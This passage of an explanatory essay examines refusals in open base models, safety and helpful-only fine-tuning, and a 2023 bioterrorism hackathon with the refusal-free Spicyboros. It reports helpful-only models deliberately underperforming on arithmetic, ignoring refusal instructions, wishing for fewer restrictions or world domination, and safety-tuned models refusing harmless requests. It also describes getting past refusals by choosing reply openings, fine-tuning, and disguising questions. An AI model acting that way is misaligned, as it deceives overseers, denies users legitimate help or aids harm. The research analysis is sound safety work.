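The gain was narrow. The same model scored 52.4 on MMLU and 35.7 on IFEval, another test of following precise instructions, while the 7B OLMo 2 chat model scored 61.6 and 72.2. Adding up to 100,000 public instruction-following examples raised the IFEval score to 70.4 and left the MATH score unchanged.

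Refusal training was just as easy to separate from the other training. Adding Ai2's safety examples to the 100,000 examples lowered the MATH score only from 74.6 to 74.2. Safety examples make up about 4% of the final data for the 32B Think model and come from three named datasets, so anyone who wants a helpful-only model can leave them out without changing the math data.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with still fewer examples. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 answers from DeepSeek R1 and reports mathematics and coding results competitive with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Updating fewer than 5% of the parameters was enough. Shuffling two-thirds of the reasoning steps in the training examples lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 13.3 points compared with training on correctly ordered steps.

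This experiment is weaker evidence about base models, because it began from a chat model that Alibaba had already post-trained. Alibaba has not published the pretraining data, so outsiders can't rule out that the model had seen similar problems, or even the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues give this as a reason for running such experiments on fully open models.

The minimum size of the fine-tuning set is still uncertain. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) finds that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough, and that ten have worked in extreme cases. But *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that the benefit varies greatly with the base model, and that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer do not consistently gain from long worked examples.

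Small models may learn better by practicing on problems with checked answers than by imitating worked solutions. In November 2026 Ai2 released five small base models, which its *Introducing Olmicro* describes as fully open. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news report, reinforcement learning raised the score of the largest, which has 2.7 billion parameters, from 37.4% to 77.3% on a 500-problem version of MATH. The model had no instruction tuning first, so it needed no worked solutions.

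## How base models answer harmful requests, and what tuning changes

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave harmful requests to three untuned base models and found that they declined about half the time. One premise of the argument about open base models is that refusals depend on training data that whoever does the tuning may leave out. This result suggests that such data is not the only source of refusals, since the untuned models would otherwise hardly ever decline.

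### Refusals before any tuning

The three base models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and LLaMA 7B, the model behind Alpaca. Each received 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. On average the base models refused 48% of them, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both the base and chat models refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that Qi and colleagues had already found refusals in two other base models, Llama 2 7B and the first Gemma 7B.

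A program counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". This crude measure misses refusals worded differently, which are probably more common in base models. It also counts apologies for not understanding the request as refusals. A reply without any of these phrases doesn't necessarily help with the request, since a base model may just repeat the instruction.

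The rates also depend on how the tester presents the request. It has to appear in a document where an answer would naturally come next, such as a transcript of a user talking to an assistant. Qwen worked with the exact format used for its chat version. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers altered its format slightly. For LLaMA, they dropped the introduction normally given to its chat version, Vicuna, because it describes a helpful and polite assistant and might have led the base model to act like one.

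A later test used Pythia, an older base model with 12 billion parameters, after a reader questioned whether Qwen and Gemma were really pure base models. With a plain transcript, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. When Vicuna's introduction was added, it refused all of them, often with a reply that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, used a better measure on a newer model, the 7B base version of Olmo 3. Their requests came from XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones in similar language. They sampled eight replies to each prompt and used a classifier to label each full reply separately for refusal and harmfulness. The base model refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones.

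The model gave harmful replies to 27.3% of the unsafe prompts, well below the 43.7% that it didn't refuse. It probably gave useful help on even fewer, because the classifier also counted replies as harmful if they only began to comply or repeated the request.

All these figures depend on the first few words of the reply, which anyone running the model can supply. With one opening, Olmo refused 99.4% of the unsafe prompts, but also 89.1% of the safe ones. With another, it refused 17.7% of the unsafe prompts and gave harmful replies to 56.5%. With an opening that Wang and colleagues had picked because it improved the model's mathematics, it refused 81.9% of the unsafe prompts, gave harmful replies to 0.2% of them, and refused only 4.2% of the safe ones. Changing only that opening's punctuation and spacing raised harmful replies to 42.4%.

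Sample conversations can steer a base model too. *Refuse without Refusal* put five example exchanges into the prompt, two of them about safety, and the untuned Llama-3.1-8B then complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends on how it is prompted, and the 48% and 56% apply only to particular ways of asking.

### Why an untuned model refuses

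The most obvious possible source of base models' refusals is chatbot text in their training data. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its answers, including its refusals, soon spread across the web. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came out later, and many of their refusals read much like a chat model's.

Wang and colleagues searched Olmo 3's public training data and found documents with paragraphs that open like a chatbot's refusal in both the pretraining and midtraining text. They collected nearly 1,200 of these documents for analysis. They also showed that the effect of starting a reply with a particular word can come from the text around that word in training. They replaced one common word with "chicken" throughout a sample of the midtraining data and retrained the model. When they started its replies with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with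 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. They ran this experiment only for reasoning, so the link between refusals and particular training documents is still a correlation.

LLaMA also refused about half of the harmful requests, which is hard to explain this way. Meta collected the model's web text before ChatGPT's release, and the other sources, which make up less than a tenth of the data, are unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. LLaMA's replies were often poor in general, so its lower ability may explain part of that difference.

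Developers also filter pretraining text and add synthetic text to it. In the discussion below *Base LLMs refuse too*, one reader pointed out that Google had filtered Gemma 2's data to remove unsafe utterances. Removing compliant answers from the data would make refusals a more likely continuation. Alibaba had included instruction data and text from older Qwen models in Qwen2's pretraining data, and the reader suspected the same of Qwen 1.5, whose data Alibaba has not described. The reader first thought that filtering explained the refusals better than chatbot text did, but withdrew the claim because of LLaMA.

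A third explanation, which doesn't depend on chatbots or filters, is that assistants in ordinary writing often turn down improper requests, and a base model continuing a transcript predicts what such a character would write. Another reader remarked that it would probably predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous. People in ordinary text also often say that they can't help because they don't know how, which would account for the many refusals in which a model claims to be incapable. Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% fits this explanation best, because the added introduction only describes the character and doesn't mention refusing.

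There is experimental evidence that such portrayals matter, although it concerns model behavior in general, not specifically answers to harmful requests. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

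The explanations are compatible. The portrayal of assistants probably gives most base models some tendency to decline, and chatbot text and filtering then make newer models decline more fluently. If so, base models may refuse more as the web and developers' own data come to include more chat model output.

Developers can also put refusals into pretraining on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) filtered and rewrote the pretraining text, added refusals, and found that the resulting base models completed significantly fewer unsafe prompts than ordinary ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserted regular reflections on safety into the pretraining text, which lowered harmful completions from 9.9% to 1.0%.

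Some of these models become too cautious. SafeLM, an earlier model with safety measures in its pretraining, refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and to design an advertisement for diapers. Adding safety data earlier in pretraining may help, since *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models trained this way refused fewer of Alpaca's harmless requests. The results for untuned models show how they respond to prompts, but provide little evidence of how they would respond after someone trained them to comply.

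### What a few hundred safety examples do

Most people who tune a base model want an assistant for some ordinary purpose, and may not think about refusals. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples, then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added. Each of these paired a harmful instruction with a safe answer from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. LLaMA 13B and another base model, Falcon 7B, gave similar results.

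The researchers read the first 50 replies to malicious instructions from the model tuned without safety examples and judged 44 of them unsafe. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests when Kissane and colleagues tested it. The two tests used different requests and measures, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable estimate of tuning's effect. Still, Alpaca's examples plausibly removed many of the refusals unintentionally, because training on 20,000 instructions with competent answers will mostly stop a model from replying that it doesn't understand.

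Adding just 100 safety examples made the replies less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000, about 2% to 5% of the data, made them much less harmful. A scoring model rated replies from 0 (not harmful) to 4. With 500 safety examples added, the tuned LLaMA averaged 1.22 on the malicious instructions, compared with 1.65 for MPT-7B-Chat, a chat model of the time whose training data included general dialogues about harmful requests.

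The safety examples had almost no effect on the model's general ability. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model got 77.2% right without them and 77.1% with 2,000. In an automated comparison with text-davinci-003, its answers won 30% of the time without safety examples and 33% with 2,000.

Safety training also led to needless refusals. Bianchi and colleagues tested 50 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about killing weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples wrongly treated more than half of these prompts as dangerous. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts like these.

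Safety training also had a rather narrow effect. Models trained to refuse harmful *questions* complied with harmful *instructions* more often than models trained to refuse those instructions. Even the model trained without safety examples gave safe replies when the researchers asked its opinion of a hateful claim, but it argued for the claim when they told it to.

Some developers include refusals in their tuning data without planning to. Guanaco, another model built on LLaMA, gave 24 unsafe replies out of 50, compared with 44. Bianchi and colleagues infer that the volunteer-written conversations in its training data contained some refusals. So the developers of a tuned model may not know how often it refuses until they test it.

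*Refuse without Refusal* repeated the experiment with newer base models and less data, using 1,024 of Alpaca's examples and 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. It also varied what the safety examples contained. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmful requests come from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and the harmless look-alikes come from XSTest and the similar OKTest.

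| Content of the 256 safety examples | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reasons that name the specific request | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

Training on 256 safety examples of the usual kind was enough to make the model refuse nearly all direct harmful requests, but it also refused most of the harmless requests that resembled them. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and said it could not give information that might cause harm or damage. The study's judge was strict and counted partial or overcautious answers as failures, so the rates look worse than they would with phrase matching.

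Models seem to learn to associate stock refusals with single words. In one test, the stock phrase appeared only in the roughly 51 training answers to requests containing the word "shoot". After training, the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", down from 88%, but its answers to harmless questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed.

Safety training on this scale is also fairly easy to get around. *Refuse without Refusal* ran the tuned Llama on four tests that include requests designed to get past a model's refusals, and the model complied with about a fifth of them.

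### Training a model to comply, and the side effects

Instruction tuning without safety examples made a 2023 base model comply with most malicious instructions, but it doesn't always have that effect on newer models. In 2026, researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes fine-tuned open base models only on harmless mathematics dialogues. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests, even though the training data contained no refusals.

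Leaving refusals out of the training data is not enough to turn such a base into a helpful-only model; it has to be trained to comply. The main side effect of that training is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

The same group examined five existing helpful-only models. Three were Anthropic's own versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The others were Jinx, a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and a Qwen3.5 model whose weights had been edited directly to remove its refusals.

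The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still declined many harmful requests. After complying with others, it often said that its answer had been inappropriate, as did Jinx. The two Qwen models often gave the Chinese government's view on topics that the government considers sensitive, so removing another kind of restriction had not removed this one.

Other faults were new or worse than before. Jinx's answers to ordinary open-ended questions included suggestions of crimes and a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4's answers occasionally included a wish for fewer restrictions, presented as a way to help users better. Four of the five models went along with users' delusions. Most also kept answering harmful requests despite instructions for the conversation to refuse them, although they obeyed other instructions of that kind. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly on arithmetic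 more often than the standard version when a good score would have interfered with its assigned goal.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how most of these models were trained, so the group also trained its own, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen chat models. Training them to comply with harmful requests reproduced many of the same faults. Training them on the same amount of harmless data neither made them comply nor caused serious misalignment, which suggests that the compliance examples were the cause. Training base models to comply often produced more emergent misalignment than the same training did in chat models.

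*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the helpful-only GPT-4o OpenAI used for internal evaluations sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. The paper calls this a likely side effect of the helpful-only training. Further fine-tuning on harmless text by human writers made the behavior worse.

The fellows' group reduced some of these faults by writing a description of a consistent helpful-only character and training models on it along with the compliance examples. The models were less misaligned, expressed less regret, and more reliably followed an instruction to refuse. They still endorsed delusions, some versions still underperformed on purpose, and they showed less sympathy to users in distress. Someone tuning a base model on a small budget might well skip this extra work.

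It is unclear how much the side effects would hinder misuse, because these tests measured the models' behavior, not the quality of their technical help. A model that expresses a wish for world domination can still answer a chemistry question correctly. The tendency to agree with users could matter more, since a novice with a mistaken plan needs a model that points out the mistake, but this is speculation.

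### Is a base model helpful-only?

Base models follow instructions unreliably, and several of those tested here refuse about half of the harmful requests in a simple transcript. A harmful request may get a refusal, a repetition of the request or a harmful answer, depending partly on details as small as punctuation.

But these refusals offer little protection against a person who is willing to do some work, because that person controls the prompt, the opening of the reply and any further training. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning can weaken the much stronger refusals of chat models, so there is little reason to expect a base model's weaker ones to hold. An ordinary base model is therefore poorly described as "helpful-only", although people can turn it into a model that fits the description.

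Some refusals now come from pretraining, so the tuner can't simply leave them out and may have to train against them. This probably adds little to the cost, but it can make the result less reliable. Once someone has published a model such as Spicyboros, a refusal-free Llama 2, everyone else can download it without tuning anything.

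## The 2023 hackathon with a refusal-free Llama 2

In October 2023, researchers at MIT and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether a model that rarely refuses would help people do serious harm. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon at which 17 people posed as bioterrorists and asked two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of that year, how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. One version almost always refused, while the other, Spicyboros, nearly always tried to help. The researchers concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models will spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well developers safeguard those models.

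The paper calls its two versions "Base" and "Spicy", which is misleading because "Base" is Meta's chat model. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily think that an untuned Llama 2 refuses nearly every malicious request, but the untuned models that Kissane and colleagues tested refused about half.

### Why the participants had to announce bad intentions

Gopal and colleagues wanted to learn about future models. They assumed that a future chat model will refuse any request for help with a pandemic agent, however innocent the wording. Llama 2's chat model was much less reliable and might answer a dangerous question that sounded harmless, but it did refuse when a user openly said that he wanted to kill people.

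They therefore reasoned that if every question stated that aim, the 2023 chat model would behave as the future one would. Comparing its answers with Spicyboros's would then show what people gain once somebody publishes a refusal-free version. To allow for the greater ability of future models, they extrapolated from Llama 2's answers to ones that would be more complete, more accurate and easier to use.

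The researchers therefore instructed each participant to play a "compulsively forthright bioterrorist". Participants typed their questions into both models, used either answer to decide what to ask next, and searched the web for papers or other material that a chatbot could not supply. The researchers had recruited them in the Boston area through professional networks. Some knew no biology, and others were graduate students in synthetic biology but not virology.

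Gopal and colleagues chose the 1918 influenza virus as a compromise. The 1918 pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, so a well-behaved model should clearly refuse to help anyone obtain the virus. But today's H1N1 strains descend from it, and people who have been exposed to them have some immunity. Based on conversations with virologists, immunologists and epidemiologists, Gopal and colleagues estimate a chance of about 95% that a released sample would fail to spread. They also withheld the key information and most of the chat logs.

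### What the participants got

Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely and asked only openly malicious questions. The chat model almost always refused them. After one refusal, it often refused later questions in the same conversation that were not openly malicious. Spicyboros nearly always attempted an answer, though it often began with a remark about ethics or the law.

To judge whether the answers were useful, the researchers privately outlined several ways of obtaining the virus, listed the information each step required, and checked the participants' chat logs against the list. No participant had gathered enough information to complete any of the routes. One came very close, and may have failed only because Spicyboros gave inadequate or misleading information at a critical point. Several others learned that someone with the right laboratory skills could feasibly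 obtain the virus. Those skills are a demanding requirement, which later trials with novices examine.

When participants had missed an item on the list, the researchers asked Spicyboros about it themselves and got the information every time. They say the model can take a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, if the user can recognise and ignore its mistakes. That condition matters a lot because the researchers already knew the answers, so they knew what to ask and which replies to discard. Their test is fairly good evidence that the information was in the weights, but little evidence of whether a novice could have found it.

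The models invented papers and figures, and this seems to have been a real obstacle for participants, who lost considerable time chasing them. One wrote that the models were mostly a good starting point for a search, although the papers they named were often fake. All but one participant found Spicyboros much more helpful than the chat model, which is to be expected because the chat model was refusing to answer.

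### Did Spicyboros start from base or chat weights?

Meta published Llama 2 as a base model and as a chat model. Spicyboros probably started from the base model, which never had safety training. But Gopal and colleagues write that Spicyboros ignores the safety training its creators gave it, which implies that somebody took the chat model and undid its refusals.

Its developer, Jon Durbin, builds models using his own program for generating training examples. The 70-billion-parameter version was available by 11 September 2023, less than two months after Meta released Llama 2, according to the upload history of TheBloke's *Spicyboros-70B-2.2-GGUF* (2023). TheBloke is an account that repackages other people's models to run on smaller computers.

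Durbin calls the model experimental and fairly general-purpose in a description that TheBloke reproduces in *Spicyboros 70B 2.2*. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, wrote most of the training data. Durbin lists 43,401 examples by category, including 5,779 on coding, 2,508 on trivia, 1,641 jokes and 715 riddles. None of the categories concerns biology or weapons. He also mentions "de-alignment" data, meant to make the model produce less savoury text, but does not list it separately, so its size is unclear.

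The source of the training data may also explain why Spicyboros raised ethical concerns before complying. Gudibande and colleagues had found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers also learn its caution, and Durbin trained Spicyboros mostly on GPT-4's output. This is a guess, and the habit could equally come from Llama 2's pretraining.

Durbin gave several reasons for removing what he called censorship. Laws differ between places and change over time. A model may confuse a word with a crime, so that it treats taking eggs from a chicken as theft. Many people handle sensitive material at work, such as court stenographers, whose equipment would be useless if it filtered out anything illegal. He also held that users are responsible for what they do with the text. These are common complaints about models that refuse too much, and nothing in his description suggests he had bioweapons in mind.

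The description says only that Durbin built this series of models on Llama 2 and Code Llama, a related Meta model. The best evidence of which weights he started from is the training script he posted, as jondurbin, for the 7-billion-parameter version of Spicyboros. It loads the base weights of Llama 2 7B. The script for the 70B version is harder to find, but it would be odd if he had used base weights for one size and chat weights for the other.

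His model names also suggest this. The hosting company Featherless says in *airoboros l2 c70b 3.1.2* that Durbin built this later model from Llama 2's 70B chat weights, and the "c" seems to distinguish it from his plain "70b" models. The company's page for Spicyboros's predecessor, *airoboros l2 70b 2.1* (2023), describes a small set of de-alignment data as reducing censorship "from the base models". This is weaker evidence, because people often use "base model" for whatever model they started from.

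If Durbin did start from the base weights, the hackathon compared two assistants built on the same base model, one with Meta's safety training and one without it. Spicyboros, the one without it, would have had no refusals taught by Meta to remove. It would be similar to Alpaca, but larger and less cautious, and would show what instruction tuning produces when the tuner adds examples of compliance.

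If he started from the chat weights, the case would instead show that a cheap round of fine-tuning can undo a company's safety training. Developers would then gain little by withholding the base model and releasing only the chat model. He more likely started from the base model, in which case we can't tell from the hackathon whether that precaution would have helped.

This limits the paper's conclusion, which covers the release of any weights "no matter how robustly safeguarded". Spicyboros supports that conclusion only for developers who publish a base model. For those who publish only a chat model, Gopal and colleagues cite a separate experiment, in which Lermen and Ladish used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of the 70B chat model. So they may well be right that refusals are easy to remove, even though their own test probably didn't involve removing any.

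The starting weights also matter when judging ability from the participants' results. If Spicyboros lacked Meta's post-training, a chat model stripped of its refusals might have helped the participants more. Gopal and colleagues say that the two models had the same capabilities, and that anyone who worked hard enough to get around the chat model's refusals could draw on them, but they report no systematic comparison of the two.

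### $200 against several million

Gopal and colleagues use Meta's figure of 1,720,320 GPU-hours for training Llama 2 70B on A100s, the type of chip that Stanford used for Alpaca. Renting a server with eight A100s cost about $15 to $25 an hour, so the 215,040 server-hours needed would cost between $3.2 million and $5.4 million, which they give as roughly $3–6 million. An individual would also have struggled to rent enough chips at once. Fine-tuning Llama 2 to create Spicyboros, by contrast, cost $200.

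In the table, the GPU-hours for the two tuning runs are calculated from their cost at the same rental prices.

| | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 2 70B | 1,720,320 | $3–6 million |
| Tuning it into Spicyboros | about 64–107 | $200 |
| Further tuning on virology papers | about 6–11 | $20 |

The original training thus cost 15,000 to 30,000 times as much as the tuning. The tuning took between 0.004% and 0.006% of the computing used in pretraining, compared with about 0.03% for Alpaca.

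The $200 figure is probably a little low, and the paper gives no source or breakdown for it. Stanford needed 24 GPU-hours for a model a tenth the size, so a similar run at 70B would take around 240 GPU-hours and cost $450 to $750. Durbin may have used a cheaper method or fewer passes through the data. The figure also seems to exclude the training examples. At Stanford's price of just under a cent each, 43,401 of them would cost about $400. The venture capital firm a16z sponsored Durbin's costs, and he asked for donations towards his OpenAI and computing bills. Even if the whole project had cost ten times what Gopal and colleagues say, that would be less than a tenth of one percent of the cost of the original training.

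Durbin put the resulting model online, so everyone else could get it for free. TheBloke then published compressed copies. The one TheBloke recommended for balanced quality needed about 44 gigabytes of memory, which a well-equipped personal computer can have.

Gopal and colleagues also note that someone posted an "uncensored" version of the 7B model within two days of Llama 2's release. Neither the speed nor the price of the tuning is evidence of whether the tuned model is dangerous, which is what the participants were there to test.

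### The missing control group

The most serious objection to the hackathon is that nobody tried the same task without a language model. A pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, raised it in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a review of the papers that policy reports cited on open models and bioterrorism. The researchers had found everything on their checklist in scientific publications and other public sources, so the information was available to experts. But they did not measure how much of it the participants would have found in the same few hours with a search engine alone.

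The hackathon's results don't show whether Spicyboros helped participants more than a search engine alone would have. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a typical participant found five of the ten items on such a list. Spicyboros helped a great deal if a group with only a search engine would have found one, but not at all if that group would also have found five. The search-only group might even have done better, since the participants lost so much time to invented references.

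The comparison had other weaknesses besides the lack of a second group. Each participant used both models and the web together, and could carry what they learned from one source over to the next. The chat logs can show what Spicyboros told a participant, but not how much of the participant's progress came from it rather than from background knowledge and web searches. The sample of seventeen people with very different training was also small for measuring anything but a large effect.

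One of the paper's authors, who was not speaking for the whole team, replied in the comments on *Propaganda or Science* and agreed that a group limited to Google would have made the experiment substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed this beforehand and decided against it "for various reasons". It was now considering adding a control group, which was still possible because the paper had left out most of the details. Participants who had read the paper might find the information more easily, but that would make the model look less useful by comparison with the search engine, so the bias would not favour an alarming result.

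The author then conceded that, because the study had no Google control group, the paper did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. The author still held that *future* open models would make pathogens easier to obtain because they would have more knowledge and hallucinate less.

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism, writing that they did not claim language models provide "otherwise unattainable" information. They claimed that a model saves a novice from reading many sources, explains difficult material simply, and lets people find out quickly whether an idea is workable. People use chatbots for things they could look up, and if a plan seems easy, more of them may attempt it.

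1a3orn answered that the experiment was then beside the point, because if the danger lies in how easy some future model will be to use, establishing it takes an argument about future models, not observations of people using Llama 2. 1a3orn also rewrote the passage about convenience for an imaginary world in which web search arrived only in 2020, replacing "LLMs" with "Google search". The passage reads just as well, but few people would accept it as a reason to ban search engines. The comparison is a good objection to the passage by itself. It is weaker against the wider claim that a model able to tutor someone through a long technical project is different in kind from a search engine, but that claim needs evidence that the hackathon didn't collect.

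The author who replied partly accepted this too, and said the team could perhaps have made the same claims without an experiment. The team had thought policymakers would find a demonstration with non-experts clearer than a report that specialists had got a model to walk them through a plan. That is an understandable reason for holding the hackathon, but a demonstration chosen to make a point clear is weaker evidence than a test whose result could have counted against it.

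1a3orn similarly complained that hardly any of this body of research could have found open models harmless. If Spicyboros had given only useless answers, Gopal and colleagues could still have expected better ones from its successors. But a few results would have undermined their argument, such as the chat model answering freely or Spicyboros continuing to refuse.

The author also defended the forecast without relying on the hackathon, asking whether people confident that language models won't help with bioweapons would also bet that the models will have about zero impact on pharmaceutical or general biological research over the next three to ten years. Those who wouldn't, the author argued, should explain why weapons research is different. This puts the burden of proof back on the critics, whose answer depends on whether people could get the same help elsewhere and whether a lack of knowledge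 is what holds attackers back.

### Would an attacker ask so openly?

The instruction to be forthright makes the experiment easy to interpret but unlike a real attack. A person planning mass murder has good reason to hide it from a company that records its users' questions. He would pose as a student or a researcher and split the project into questions that look harmless individually.

In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, the author gave examples of questions that a newcomer to a laboratory could now ask a language model instead of a senior student. A critic replied that a closed commercial model would answer such questions as well, and estimated that more than 80% of the relevant laboratory questions can be phrased innocently. If the danger comes from those questions, restricting open weights will not stop people from getting answers.

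Something like this happened at the hackathon. One participant asked Spicyboros how to disguise the project and used its suggestion to get past the chat model's refusals. This was only one case, and the 2023 chat model was not the perfectly guarded model the researchers wanted to simulate. But it shows that the contrast between the two models depended partly on the rule that participants should not lie.

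Gopal and colleagues could reply that their future chat model would detect such disguises, or would withhold dangerous information from everybody. The second option would also deny it to legitimate researchers, and it gets harder to sustain as the questions become more basic. A company that serves a model itself can also use monitoring and customer checks, which the author who replied favoured. Openly malicious questions therefore probably give an upper estimate of the advantage that a refusal-free open model offers over a closed one. The true advantage depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work against users who conceal their purpose, which the hackathon did not try to measure.

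### The virology papers

Before using Spicyboros, the researchers tuned Durbin's released version on journal articles about the 1918 virus, which they found by searching PubMed, a public database of medical papers. They expected people who want to summarise a scientific literature to do this kind of tuning routinely. The tuning cost about $20 and used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

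Critics also objected that if a model has just been trained on the relevant papers, its answers may reflect the papers more than the model. 1a3orn remarked that nobody blames search software for the contents of the documents it indexes.

On 1 November 2023 the researchers posted a second version of their paper, in which they wrote that the virology tuning did not appreciably increase the model's accuracy or capabilities. According to 1a3orn, this statement was not in the first version. If the tuning made so little difference, the information that participants obtained came from Llama 2's pretraining or, much less likely, from Durbin's general-purpose examples.

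The paper presents no results to support the statement, such as a comparison of Spicyboros's answers to the same questions with and without the extra tuning. 1a3orn found it suspicious that the finding appeared only after the criticism it answered. The researchers may well have noticed the lack of improvement while preparing for the hackathon, since volunteers had tested earlier models for them. But readers can't check whether the extra tuning helped, and researchers relying on an informal impression could easily have missed a moderate gain on a narrow subject.

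It is also only one attempt, with $20 worth of training and a method that changes few weights. A larger effort might have taught the model more. The result led 1a3orn to the hopeful conclusion that a model released without knowledge of virology would be hard to teach later. The Deep Ignorance project went on to test this idea directly.

### Liability and insurance instead of a ban

Gopal and colleagues proposed making developers pay for the risk of releasing open weights, but did not ask governments to prohibit such releases. They granted that free access to current models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but they were certain that free access to future models would.

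They started from a gap they saw in the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. If a terrorist caused a pandemic with the help of a refusal-free model, they expected the law to hold liable whoever had tuned and published that version, who might be an unknown person with no money. The company that had trained the original model would probably owe nothing, even though it could have foreseen the tuning.

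The proposal borrows from the rules for nuclear power, under which the owner of a plant pays for any damage it causes, regardless of fault. It has four parts.

1. Lawmakers define a catastrophe by the number of deaths, the economic damage or both, for instance as some fraction of the toll of Covid-19.
2. A developer whose weights have spread is liable if the model contributes to a catastrophe, directly or indirectly. The catastrophe must have been foreseeable, which requires evidence that people knew of the risk. Lawmakers may cap the amount, as the Price-Anderson Act does for American nuclear plants.
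3. Developers must carry insurance against this liability, with severe criminal penalties for those who don't.
4. The rule covers weights that a developer publishes, leaks by accident, or loses to an insider or an outside thief.

Insurers would set the premiums, charging nothing extra for a model with no feasible path to a catastrophe and more for models with greater biological abilities. Because insurers charge more when they are uncertain, developers would have a reason to pay outside experts for thorough tests without legislators having to specify them. The expected cost of a disaster would fall on those who chose to take the risk instead of on taxpayers.

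Under these rules, a company that keeps its weights private would also need insurance in case someone steals them. But the proposal would not make it liable if a terrorist got the same help through its ordinary service by disguising his questions, as the hackathon participant did. That difference is justified only if closed models are much safer in practice.

A critic in the discussion below *Propaganda or Science* argued that the proposed insurance requirement would amount to a ban. If governments had required catastrophe insurance from everyone who released open-source software in 1995, the critic wrote, 99.9% of that software would never have come out. The paper's author had described the insurance scheme as more modest than customer checks and safeguards on models that companies serve themselves.

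Who is right depends mostly on how high the premium is for a model that is probably harmless but has not been proven so. A company like Meta could pay for an evaluation and some insurance, but a university group or a volunteer who releases a model for free has no income from it, so even a moderate charge could stop the release. The rule that developers of harmless models pay nothing doesn't help them much if proving harmlessness is expensive. Lawmakers could exempt models below some level of ability, but they would then have to choose the level, which the proposal was meant to leave to the market.

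The charge for a highly capable model could be more than anyone can afford. Covid-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, which is more than any insurer could pay, so a policy without a cap might be impossible to buy. A cap makes insurance available, but the public again bears the damage above it. Insurers also have no past claims to price from, so they would have to rely on tests of how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. The hackathon could not have measured this because it had no control group.

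## The dispute over marginal risk

The *marginal risk* of publishing a model is the harm to expect if the developer publishes it, minus the harm to expect if the developer doesn't:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Much of the dispute is about the second term, because people disagree about what attackers would have without the release. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. In its example, biological attacks cause an expected 10,000 deaths a year after a new open model is released.

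| What attackers would have without the release | Expected deaths a year without it | Marginal risk of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Books and internet search | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Also a closed model with strong safeguards | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| Also a closed model with weak safeguards | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Also open models that are nearly as good | 9,500 | 500 |

The same release can look very dangerous or almost harmless, depending on which row of the table is used. A developer deciding whether to publish should use the row that matches current conditions, which include the many open models already available. Most uplift studies address the first row. The 2023 hackathon had no control group, so its results could not establish the risk even for that row.

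### Can attackers get the same help elsewhere?

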